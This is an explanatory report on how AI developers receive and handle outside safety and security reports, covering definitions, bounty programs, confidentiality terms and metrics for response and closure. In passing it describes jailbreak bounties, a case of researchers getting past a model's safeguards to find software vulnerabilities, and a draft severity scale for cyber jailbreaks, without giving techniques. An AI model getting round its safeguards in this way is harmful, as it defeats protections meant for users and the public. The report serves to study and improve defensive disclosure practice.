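# How AI developers respond to outside safety reports, and how to measure it

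## What is an external safety reporting channel, and when is a report answered or closed?

An external safety reporting channel is any route by which people outside an AI company can report a safety or security problem in its systems, such as a web form, an email address, a program that pays for valid reports, or a button beside a chatbot's answer. Developers test their models before release, but they can't foresee every use, and customers and independent researchers keep finding problems afterwards. For any report they send, it matters whether the sender gets a real answer and whether the problem goes away.

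AI companies took the idea of an external reporting channel from software security, where *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* has been practiced for about 30 years. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker gets time to fix it before the details become public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a disclosure process. Along with the process, AI developers inherited security engineers' idea of what counts as a problem.

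### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Imagine a pharmacy chain whose website has a chatbot, built on a large developer's AI model.

*Flaw* is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone. If the pharmacy wants its chatbot to give neutral advice, but the chatbot pushes the most expensive brand whenever a customer sounds worried, the chatbot has a flaw.

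A *vulnerability* is a security flaw. CVE, the program that keeps the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities, limits the term to weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. For example, the chatbot has a vulnerability if a customer can read a stranger's prescriptions by typing a specially written message.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes a *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to harm, from an *incident*, which is the harm itself. It counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment as harm. Suppose the chatbot reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms and so recommends more than twice the right dose. This is a hazard, and it becomes an incident if a parent gives the dose and the child ends up in hospital.

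The terms overlap because one report can describe both something an attacker could use and something that has already hurt someone. The form that Longpre and colleagues built begins with a question about each, then has one about whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Because merely possessing that evidence may be a crime, the form sends those reporters elsewhere.

Definitions of "flaw" differ somewhat. Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This gives reporters a firm standard to cite, but a developer that documents very little of its intent will have very few flaws under this definition. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to publish much fuller documentation of what each model is for. The definition in *FLARE-AI* also covers unwritten policies, which keeps developers from avoiding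 flaws by writing little down but invites more arguments over what an unwritten policy requires.

### Why a security program may turn a safety flaw away

The dosing error involves no attacker, stolen data or broken server, so a security team could correctly reject a report of it under its own rules.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI in them. Only 48 had a disclosure policy that mentioned AI problems. Those policies declared unauthorized access to data in scope nine times and never out of scope. They declared jailbreaks (techniques that make a model produce what its safeguards should block) in scope three times and out of scope eight times. Hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, was in scope once and out of scope six times, and harmful or insecure output was in scope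 ten times and out of scope twelve times.

The companies' reasons were that such reports showed too little demonstrable impact (eight companies), that the behavior was what they expected of the model (seven), and that the problem could not be reproduced reliably (five). Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a fair point about security, because someone who jailbreaks their own chat has not broken into anyone else's account. It is a much weaker point about safety, where the worry is often that the user will use the answer to harm someone else. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents, most of which concerned unsafe content, the area the policies cover least consistently.

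A harder problem, which better-written policies wouldn't solve, is that AI models are expected to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a complaint that a spam filter let one bad email through is nearly useless to the company, while a repeatable method for getting past the filter is valuable. Much of what people want to report about AI falls between these two cases and needs statistical evidence. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports about a model's output state how often the bad output appears. But a company can still dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is operating within its normal error rate, and an outsider has no data with which to dispute it.

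### The kinds of channel

A flaw that is out of scope for one channel may be welcome in another, so it matters which one the reporter picks.

A *vulnerability disclosure program* is a published policy that explains how to report security problems and how the company will handle reports. It pays nothing but often promises some protection from legal action. A *bug bounty* is a similar program that pays for valid reports, and some bounties are open only to invited researchers. In the sample that Piao and colleagues studied, 40% of companies ran a bounty and about 16% ran an unpaid program. Another 21 companies offered little more than a contact address or similar. The remaining 36% had no public channel.

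A dedicated safety email address is the cheapest option. Longpre and Appel consider it inadequate because plain email doesn't let reporters stay anonymous while they help the company reproduce and mitigate the flaw, and doesn't help the company sort the reports. A button in the product reaches ordinary users who would never look for a disclosure policy, but reports of dangerous dosage advice may be mixed in with complaints about the chatbot's tone. Cybersecurity agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK raised a similar concern in joint guidance in July 2026. According to TechInformed's summary, they warned that security reports sent to general customer-support channels may be overlooked, undervalued or accidentally disclosed.

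Instead of reporting directly to the developer, a person can use a coordinator or a government portal. A *coordinator* is an independent body that takes a report and passes it to every company affected. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also coordinates reports, and under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* it aims for the agency, company and reporter to publish at the same time. Coordinators matter for AI because a flaw in one model often turns up in others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. A *government portal* takes reports on behalf of a public authority and can require a lot of information. CISA's incident form has 18 to 20 required fields, while the form for OpenAI's security bounty has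 four.

An external safety reporting channel is different from internal whistleblowing and from testing that a developer commissions. A whistleblower is typically an employee, who knows the company from inside and risks their job by speaking. A hired tester has a contract, an agreed scope and a contact at the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, scores bug bounties, outside testing before release and whistleblower protection as separate indicators. Some cases are hard to classify, probably including invitation-only bounties. But a company may treat its contractors very well and still ignore a stranger who submits a web form, so evidence about how it treats one group is poor evidence about how it treats the other.

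### The life of a report

Suppose a nurse notices the chatbot's dosing error and reports it to the developer of the underlying model. If everything goes well, her report passes through nine steps.

| Step | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The nurse submits her questions, the chatbot's answers and the date | Nurse and developer |
| Acknowledged | An automatic message confirms receipt | Nurse and developer |
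| Triaged | Staff judge whether the report is valid, in scope and severe, and who should handle it | Developer, plus the bounty platform if one does the sorting |
| Substantive reply | Someone tells her the decision or the next step | Nurse and developer |
| Escalated | The report goes to people who can change the product or notify an authority | Developer, plus any authority it notifies |
| Mitigated | The developer retrains the model, adds a filter or changes its instructions | Developer; users may notice different answers |
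| Retested | Someone puts the original questions again, with variations | Whoever runs the test |
| Closed | The developer records an end to the case, with a reason | Developer; the nurse only if someone tells her |
| Disclosed | The nurse, the developer or a coordinator publishes an account | Everyone |

The order can vary. A developer may mitigate a serious problem before anyone writes back, and some reporters publish early.

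Outsiders can't see the steps in the middle of the table. The nurse hears nothing whether an engineer is working on her report or nobody has opened it. A delay can also come from missing information rather than bad faith. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. The nurse may not know even that, since she saw only a pharmacy's website.

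CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which adapts an international standard for handling software vulnerabilities, divides the process somewhat differently, into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Replying to the reporter and closing the report are not separate phases. Under this scheme, the reporter's role during remediation is to confirm the fix.

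Confirming a fix is harder with AI than with ordinary software. A conventional patch usually has a version number, and a researcher can install it and test it, but most consumer AI models run on the developer's own servers. Cattell and colleagues point out that users can't see which version they are talking to, and that a problem no longer reproduces once the developer has repaired it, so a latecomer can't establish that it ever existed. Models also answer with some randomness. An error that appears once in twenty tries on average has about a 36% chance of not appearing in twenty tries, even with no repair. A filter may also catch the nurse's exact wording but miss a parent's differently phrased question, so the parent still gets the wrong dose. The term *verified closure* is therefore worth reserving for cases where a developer closes a report as fixed and a retest confirms that the problem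 is gone.

Plain closure is broader, since a developer can close a report as partly mitigated, an accepted risk, a duplicate, out of scope or wrong. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets a stricter standard for when the process ends. Participants keep asking what they should do and who else needs to know until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The developer could mark the nurse's case closed in its records well before then, while the pharmacy and any other business using the same model were still unaware of the error.

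### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, as the Chinese startup DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the company's defenses from outside. They mapped about 30 of its internet-facing addresses and, within minutes, found a database that anyone could open and fully control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys.

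According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, Wiz's researchers were unsure how to contact DeepSeek, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. They received no response, but the exposure was gone within half an hour of the messages. In *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Satter quotes Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak as saying it took "less than an hour".

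Both figures come from Wiz. Only DeepSeek could confirm that the messages prompted the repair, but the timing makes any other explanation unlikely. DeepSeek fails completely on responsiveness, since it had no contact point and neither acknowledged the messages nor replied to them, but it did about as well on the repair as any company could. This was a *silent fix*, a repair made without telling the person who reported the problem.

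Wiz thought it likely that others had already found the data, and locking the database could not retrieve any copies they had made. The access keys in the logs would also have needed replacing, which outsiders cannot observe.

A developer can also answer and close a report without fixing the problem. Two days after the nurse writes, an engineer who has reproduced the dosing error might thank her and explain that the company accepts the risk because no model is perfect. That reply is prompt, honest and substantive, but the developer closes the report and the chatbot keeps doubling doses. Several of the policies that Piao and colleagues read already contain wording for such a reply. GitHub's mentions accepting "the low risk as a security/usability trade-off", and OpenAI's describes some problems as ones that "cannot be fixed directly".

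Such a letter is sometimes the right response, because some reports are mistaken and others describe the ordinary error rate of a system that works as well as anyone knows how to make it. When a developer repairs a problem without replying, the reporter can't tell whether to keep trying, call in a coordinator or warn the public. Wiz could check for itself before it published, because a database is either open to outsiders or it isn't. If the nurse asked the chatbot her question again and got a correct answer, she would not know whether the developer had repaired the model or she had just been given one of its better replies.

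## Which channels do AI developers offer, and what do they promise?

Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. The reliability of these figures depends on which companies the researchers chose and how they interpreted the policies.

### Policies at 264 companies

Piao and colleagues drew their sample from Gartner, a market-research firm whose product lists businesses use when deciding what to buy. They took its lists for nine AI-related categories and merged the duplicates. The companies range from developers of large models to makers of AI apps and machine-learning tools. They left out consultancies and companies that had only put a chatbot on their website, so the pharmacy chain from the earlier example would not count, though the developer of its model would. They warn that their results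 may not hold for small vendors that build on someone else's model, and their first look at such vendors suggests they are further behind.

For each company, they looked for a security.txt file (a standard file in which websites publish a security contact), searched the main bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the company's site. They found 168 policies or contact pages, and nothing at the other 96 companies. They may have missed a few, but they searched harder than most reporters would, so a channel they missed is not much use. Some of the 96 described their security practices publicly, while 27% of the whole sample offered neither a channel nor such a description. Only 8% of the companies that provide AI models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

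The researchers then sorted the text of each policy into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards, legal protection and commitments to respond, mostly by following the headings. For the 48 policies that mention AI they went further. They cut the relevant passages into 422 units and labeled each by theme. Two of them labeled the same 100 units separately and compared results using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

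κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the two coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time. The coders' kappa was 0.816, which is high. If they would have agreed on half the units by chance, for example, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 91%. One author labeled the rest.

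This check supports the study's findings on AI-specific wording, including that only three of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks accept reports about them. Just 5% of the 264 companies accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation.

The most important finding for responsiveness is that 65% of the policies that mention AI include a commitment about response times, compared with 31% of the rest. The researchers decided by discussion which policies had one and did not test whether separate coders would agree, because they considered the headings clear enough. That seems reasonable for identifying whether a policy has a section on response times, but it is little help in judging how much the section promises. Some companies named a period, such as 90 days, while others wrote that they would "get back to you as soon as possible".

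Companies that put more work into their policies are probably more likely both to mention AI and to make a commitment, so the gap between 65% and 31% also doesn't show that companies take AI reports more seriously than other reports. Policies that mention AI were more complete in almost every respect. For instance, 67% of them offered reporters some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the rest. A company can also promise quick answers to security reports while excluding model behavior from the same program. That promise wouldn't help the nurse with the dosing error. Multiplying the two percentages by the number of policies in each group gives about 68 companies with any commitment, or roughly a quarter of the sample.

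A company whose policy never mentions AI may still accept reports of AI problems. Piao and colleagues classified 115 companies as "silent", and 49 of these use a bounty platform that has added AI categories to its submission form. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, was also silent, but it had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through its AI agent. Researchers can report to such companies, but can't know beforehand whether anyone will consider the report valid. Another eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate form or email address that paid nothing. It is unclear from the study which department reads those messages.

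Policies also change quickly. The earliest AI-related change the researchers found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. About 70% of mentions of AI in the policies date from 2023 and 2024. The study's data end in August 2025, and at least one large developer has since reorganized its channels.

### What twelve reporting systems ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems before designing their own, which can send one report to several recipients. Four of the 12 belong to AI developers, and the others to coordinators, government bodies, incident databases and similar organizations. One of them, from the OECD, is a proposed framework that some governments use internally, so the public can't submit reports through it.

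| Reporting system | Required fields | Accepts anonymous reports | Has a process for sharing reports | Offers a route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security form | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | No | No | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | No | Yes | No |
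| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI) | 15 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN (AI bounty) | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC (incident repository) | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's two forms differ sharply. A security researcher who uses the bounty form fills in four fields and has a route to publishing the finding. The nurse would use the content form, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a way for general users and developers to report content that breaks OpenAI's rules. That form has more fields and offers no route to publication and no process for passing her report to anyone else.

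A "yes" for sharing means only that the organization has a process for it, which it may not use. The researchers also found that only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include a question about whether the problem is already public or soon will be. People who receive reports said they need this information to decide what to handle first, so leaving it out could affect how quickly a developer reacts.

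Many people who want to report a flaw never reach a reporting form. Longpre and colleagues spoke to AI researchers who look for flaws, and many didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited their finding. Even fewer had heard of the coordinators. People without that expertise, such as nurses, are unlikely to find the right form either.

The researchers looked at ten of the systems between July and September 2025, and at Google's form and OpenAI's content form in January 2026. One row of the table is already out of date because Anthropic has closed the program behind its security form and now directs reporters to its paid bounty. Bounty testers must put their username from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, in their web requests. The username can be a pseudonym, but that is still less anonymous than submitting a form without a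 name.

### Seven developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers bug bounties, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the institute's questionnaire. xAI (now part of SpaceX), DeepSeek and Mistral did not, so their entries are based only on public material. The table below follows the index and adds Anthropic's own policies, the cyber jailbreak program it announced at the end of June, and the separate content channels that Longpre and colleagues found at OpenAI and Google.

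| Developer | Scope | Who may report | Response time | Confidentiality | Route for model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security of infrastructure and code; universal biological jailbreaks; cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone for security; selected participants for the biological bounty; security researchers for cyber | Security: acknowledgement within three business days. Jailbreaks: none stated | Security: silence until Anthropic agrees in writing. Biological bounty: non-disclosure agreement | Email, a public form for biological jailbreaks, or the jailbreak programs |
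| OpenAI | Security; universal biological jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 (April 23 to June 22, 2026) | Biological program: by invitation or application | Biological program: none stated | Biological program: non-disclosure agreement covering everything | Content form |
| Google | AI vulnerabilities and some kinds of abuse | Anyone not under sanctions | "Promptly", with fixes "in a sensible timeframe" | Reporter chooses when to publish but should give notice | Separate channel for content |
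| Meta | Privacy and security, such as extracting training data | Anyone | None stated | Reasonable time for Meta to investigate first | None listed |
| xAI | Security of accounts, data and infrastructure | Researchers, through HackerOne | Usually about one day for triage and three weeks to resolve | Silence until the report is closed | None listed; the bounty excludes it |
| DeepSeek | No public bounty found | – | – | – | None listed |
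| Mistral | No public bounty found | – | – | – | None listed |

xAI is the only one of the seven with a figure for how long a fix takes. But its bounty covers conventional security problems, and the company explicitly excludes model behavior and AI safety. If its chatbot doubled a child's dose, neither the one day nor the three weeks would apply. The figures are also usual times rather than promises, and the index dates the program's last update to March 2025.

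The index contradicts itself about Meta. The summary lists among Meta's progress highlights that its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed comparison describes a bounty restricted to privacy and security issues and links to Meta's page on scope. The table above uses the detailed entry, which is more believable because the summary gives no support for its claim. Meta may run a second, less visible program, so a researcher with evidence of a catastrophic risk would be wise to ask Meta before relying on the bounty's terms.

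The institute also describes Anthropic's bounties as private and gives no response time for them. But on May 7, almost four weeks before the index's cut-off date, Anthropic had posted a security policy that promised a response within three days. The "none stated" entries for other companies may be incomplete in the same way. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the institute searched for bounties, not for every possible contact address, so "no public bounty" does not prove that nobody there reads reports. However, Wiz found no obvious contact point at DeepSeek when it looked in January 2025.

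Google's promise is the broadest, since it covers both replying and fixing, but nobody could tell when the company had broken it. Anthropic promises less but is more specific. It will acknowledge a security report within three business days, though an automatic message would satisfy this, and then "promptly evaluate" the findings. If it decides, at its sole discretion, that the vulnerability is real, it will confirm this to the reporter and take appropriate steps "to the extent feasible". If it rejects the report, the reporter is covered only by a more general promise of "best efforts to keep you updated". Anthropic could therefore take months to reach a decision without clearly breaking its promises.

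In the same policy, Anthropic says it is working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. It still welcomes reports of new ones, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the general fix would deal with them. This is a sensible way to avoid fixing the same weakness repeatedly, but it means that a reporter may see a report closed as a "duplicate" while the problem still exists.

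The size of their bounties suggests that developers value some reports about model behavior. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in 2024 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, up to $35,000 by 2026. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past its safeguards on all five test questions with a single technique. Google pays up to $20,000 for AI problems, Meta up to $30,000 and xAI up to $20,000. But the Anthropic and OpenAI jailbreak bounties concern biological threats and are open only to people the company has accepted, so a stranger with an ordinary safety problem can't use them.

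### Where to send a jailbreak

Anthropic gives differing instructions for reporting a jailbreak, a way to make its chatbot Claude give answers that its safeguards should block. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty and asks people to email them to an address for model bugs. Under its responsible disclosure policy, the same report goes to a different address, for user safety. If the jailbreak is universal and concerns biological threats, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a public web form, and accepted participants can use a HackerOne program instead. Anthropic says one aim of that program is to create "one central legitimate channel" for reporting publicly available jailbreaks.

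On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced another HackerOne program, which lets security researchers submit possible jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. The program followed a dispute over one outside report. Earlier that month, Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls the same day Anthropic announced the program.

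Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it promised to begin preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". This is the firmest promise about model behavior that any of the seven companies has made, as far as the index and Anthropic's own pages show. But it applies only after Anthropic has confirmed the jailbreak's severity, and Anthropic set no deadline for doing that.

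Severity therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic has published a draft scale for it, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It has four components:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different attacks the technique helps with
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
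- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the report counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

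The fourth component, discoverability, could work against careful reporters. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is already public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a jailbreak reported only to Anthropic may get a lower severity level, and perhaps a slower response, than the same jailbreak posted on social media. Assessors could correct for this by raising the level, but they are not required to. The scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it can't be used to rate a dosing error.

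Choosing the right address is difficult for reporters because it depends on judgments that Anthropic is better placed to make, such as whether a technique is universal. Anthropic gives no response time for its model-bug address or the cyber program, and the institute found none for the biological bounty.

### What reporters may say in public

A reporter who gets no answer can usually put pressure on the company by publishing the report. The confidentiality terms determine how far the reporter can do this, and they vary more between developers than the promises about response times do.

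Google gives reporters the most control over disclosure. According to the Future of Life Institute, they choose when to disclose, but Google expects advance notice even if it hasn't paid for the report or fixed the problem. Google may withhold a reward from someone whose disclosure puts users in immediate danger. Meta asks for a reasonable time to investigate, which implies a limit on the wait.

xAI requires researchers to keep their findings confidential until the report is closed, and the company normally decides when to close it. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities, but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. A researcher who publishes without it may lose the policy's protection from legal action, since Anthropic decides whether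 someone has acted in good faith under its terms.

The jailbreak bounties have the strictest terms. Participants in Anthropic's biological program sign a non-disclosure agreement that lets them reveal only that the program exists and that they take part. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a working method for getting biological weapons advice out of a chatbot is dangerous, and the danger may last long after the first fix. It's much harder to see why the dates of a company's replies should be secret. A participant could reveal that OpenAI took three days or three months to answer without giving away anything about the technique, but an agreement that covers all communications rules this out. So the people who report the most serious known failures of model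 behavior are among those least able to tell anyone how the company responded.

### What developers promised governments

The companies chose all of these terms themselves, but several developers had already made promises to governments about outside reports. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to a set of voluntary commitments announced by the White House. They promised to reward outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, such as unsafe behavior, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI systems to existing bounties. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, encourages organizations to consider similar incentives, to keep records of reported incidents and to reduce the risks. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, have a single clause on outside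 reports, which promises incentives for third parties to find and report issues and vulnerabilities.

None of the three sets a deadline for acknowledging a report, answering it or fixing the problem. They deal mainly with encouraging people to report, and a company can keep that promise by opening a bounty, however long it takes to handle the reports.

Voluntary commitments may still have had some effect on policies. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively support AI reports, and three of these mention following frameworks such as the White House commitments or the Hiroshima code. This is weak evidence, since the same companies might have opened channels anyway. Anthropic's account of how it meets its voluntary commitments lists the user-safety email address and open channels to researchers for "informal reporting of potential issues or concerns", though a commitment this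 loose is easy to satisfy with an email address.

The Seoul clause has been even looser in practice. Mistral and xAI both signed it, but two years later the Future of Life Institute could find no public bounty at Mistral, and xAI's bounty excluded model behavior. xAI could fairly answer that its security bounty rewards people for reporting vulnerabilities, which is part of what it promised.

Developers accept that deadlines can be reasonable. Anthropic sets them when it uses its models to find flaws in other organizations' software. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) says the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, starting with reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. Less serious flaws get 45 days. If nobody answers its first message, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after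 15 days instead of 30. It argues that a long silence no longer protects users because AI has made others more likely to find the same flaw.

Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, and it has been holding back some serious reports that are already past the old 90-day limit. A jailbreak may well deserve similar flexibility, because retraining a model or adding a filter can take longer than patching code and may not fully work. But that doesn't explain the difference for ordinary security flaws, the kind Anthropic's own bounty covers. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of those within three business days, but sets no date after which it agrees that the reporter may publish.

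## How can response and closure be measured?

A developer that ignores almost half of the reports it receives could still truthfully say that it typically answers within four days. Whether that figure is informative depends on which events start and stop the clock and which reports are counted. Ten measures cover most of what can happen to a report.

### Definitions and formulas

Four of the measures are waiting times. Each runs from the date the reporter first sent the report to the date of the event that ends the wait.

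| Waiting time | What stops the clock | Reports included |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | The reporter receives any confirmation of receipt, automatic or not | All |
| Time to substantive reply | The reporter receives a decision or next step, in a message showing that someone assessed the report | All |
| Time to triage | The developer records whether the report is valid, in scope and severe | All |
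| Time to mitigation | A change that removes or reduces the problem reaches users | All valid reports |

The median is the best single summary of these times. One report that took a year can dominate an average, and the median can often be calculated even when some reports have no answer yet.

The other six measures are shares.

| Share | Formula |
|---|---|
| Answered within *d* days | Reports with a substantive reply by day *d* ÷ all reports sent at least *d* days before observation ended |
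| Escalation rate | Serious reports passed to people who can change the product or notify an authority ÷ all serious reports |
| Closure rate by reason | Reports closed for that reason ÷ all reports |
| Verified closure rate | Reports closed as fixed that also pass a retest ÷ all reports |
| Reopening rate | Reports closed as fixed whose problem returns within a set period ÷ all reports closed as fixed |
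| Severity agreement | Reports to which reporter and developer gave the same severity ÷ all reports that both rated |

Response time should be measured from when a report first reaches any of the developer's channels, even the wrong one. In 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, one team sorts the reports for both this program and the security program, and may move reports between them. If timing restarted with each move, a report could wait weeks and still appear to get a quick answer.

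Deciding whether a reply is substantive takes some judgment. A useful test is whether the reply is specific to the report. "We reproduced the dosing error in two of ten attempts and have passed it to the model team" passes, while "We take safety seriously and are looking into this" fails because the developer could have sent it to any reporter.

Agreement on severity needs the most care to measure, because two people can often agree by chance. Suppose a reporter and a developer each call 80% of reports minor and 20% serious. They would agree on 68% of reports by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 70%, Cohen's kappa, the measure Piao and colleagues used to compare their coders, is only 0.06. The direction of disagreement also matters, so downgrades and upgrades need separate counts. Bounties pay more for severe problems, which tempts reporters to rate too high and companies to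 rate too low. Low agreement doesn't show which side is wrong, so someone independent has to rate a sample.

According to a 2024 copy of its security bounty rules, OpenAI can change a report's priority "at OpenAI's sole discretion" but promises a detailed explanation for any downgrade. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, a guide for companies that run bounties, recommends explaining every severity decision, even when the reporter agrees with it. In its sample explanation, the company calculates a medium score of 5.3, then raises the rating to high because the attacker gets direct access to a database. Much of the rating is therefore a matter of judgment, even with a numerical scale.

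### What the standards and the bounty platforms measure

The international standards describe a process but mostly leave the numbers to each company. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers how a company deals with people who report vulnerabilities to it. Its clauses on acknowledging reports, assessing them and staying in touch with the reporter correspond to the first three waiting times. But ISO lists only one specific element as required in a disclosure policy, which is a preferred way to make contact. It recommends setting expectations about communication and treats a disclosure timeline as optional.

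ISO's companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how a company handles vulnerabilities internally and has a clause on monitoring that process. In *ISO/IEC 30111*, a summary for the security firm Fluid Attacks, Ruiz writes that companies should track how quickly they verify and repair vulnerabilities and whether the repairs are complete. This supports measuring both time to mitigation and verified closure. But Ruiz adds that the handling process ends if a report is a duplicate or has no security implications. The dosing error the nurse reported has no security implications, so a company could follow the standard and never measure what became of her report.

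CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) explains that CISA required US civilian agencies to have disclosure policies but set no deadlines, because deadlines might cause rushed fixes. The policies instead include target times to help agencies set and track performance metrics. This approach is reasonable, but it only works if someone looks at the metrics.

Bounty platforms publish figures for response and closure. HackerOne's *Response Target Metrics* defines four intervals: to first response, to triage, from triage to payment, and to closure. HackerOne allows companies at most five business days for a first response and ten for triage, and it may stop a company from receiving new reports until the company has dealt with the overdue ones. Few other arrangements penalize slow replies. HackerOne recommends closing reports within 30 business days, or six weeks,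 but sets no maximum.

What stops these clocks differs from the definitions above in several ways:

- **First response.** A public comment from the company's team counts, and so does a change to the report's status or severity. HackerOne ignores messages from its own bot but counts automated replies that a company's software posts with an access token. The *Maturity Framework* is stricter. It asks for a human response within three business days and rejects automated acknowledgements, but nobody enforces it.
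- **Closure.** Marking a report as resolved, informative, not applicable, duplicate or spam stops the clock. Of these, only "resolved" means that the company fixed the problem. Intigriti, another platform, also uses "closed" for both confirmed fixes and rejections.
- **Waiting for the reporter.** The clock pauses when the company asks for more information. This is fair to a developer who can't reproduce a flaw, but the reporter's wait continues. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report left in this state for more than 30 days closes automatically.
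- **Reopening.** If a company closes a report and later reopens it, the original figures stand.

Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, starts its "mean time to resolve" only once the company has accepted a report. If a company took five months to accept a report and then fixed the problem the next day, its time to resolve would be one day. If it marks the report as resolved straight after triage, the figure is zero. Bugcrowd measures the earlier stages separately and asks companies to accept reports within seven days of triage, but the resolution figure alone can make a company look much faster than it is.

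A program's public HackerOne page shows rolling three-month averages and the percentage of reports from the past 90 days that met the standards for first response and triage. The indicator is green at 75% or above, so a company can miss the standards on a quarter of its reports and stay green. Neither standard depends on whether the company fixed the reported problem.

### Unanswered reports and the median

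A report is *censored* if it is still unanswered or open when observation ends. Its full waiting time is unknown but longer than the time observed. Leaving out censored reports makes waits look shorter than they are, because it tends to remove the longest ones.

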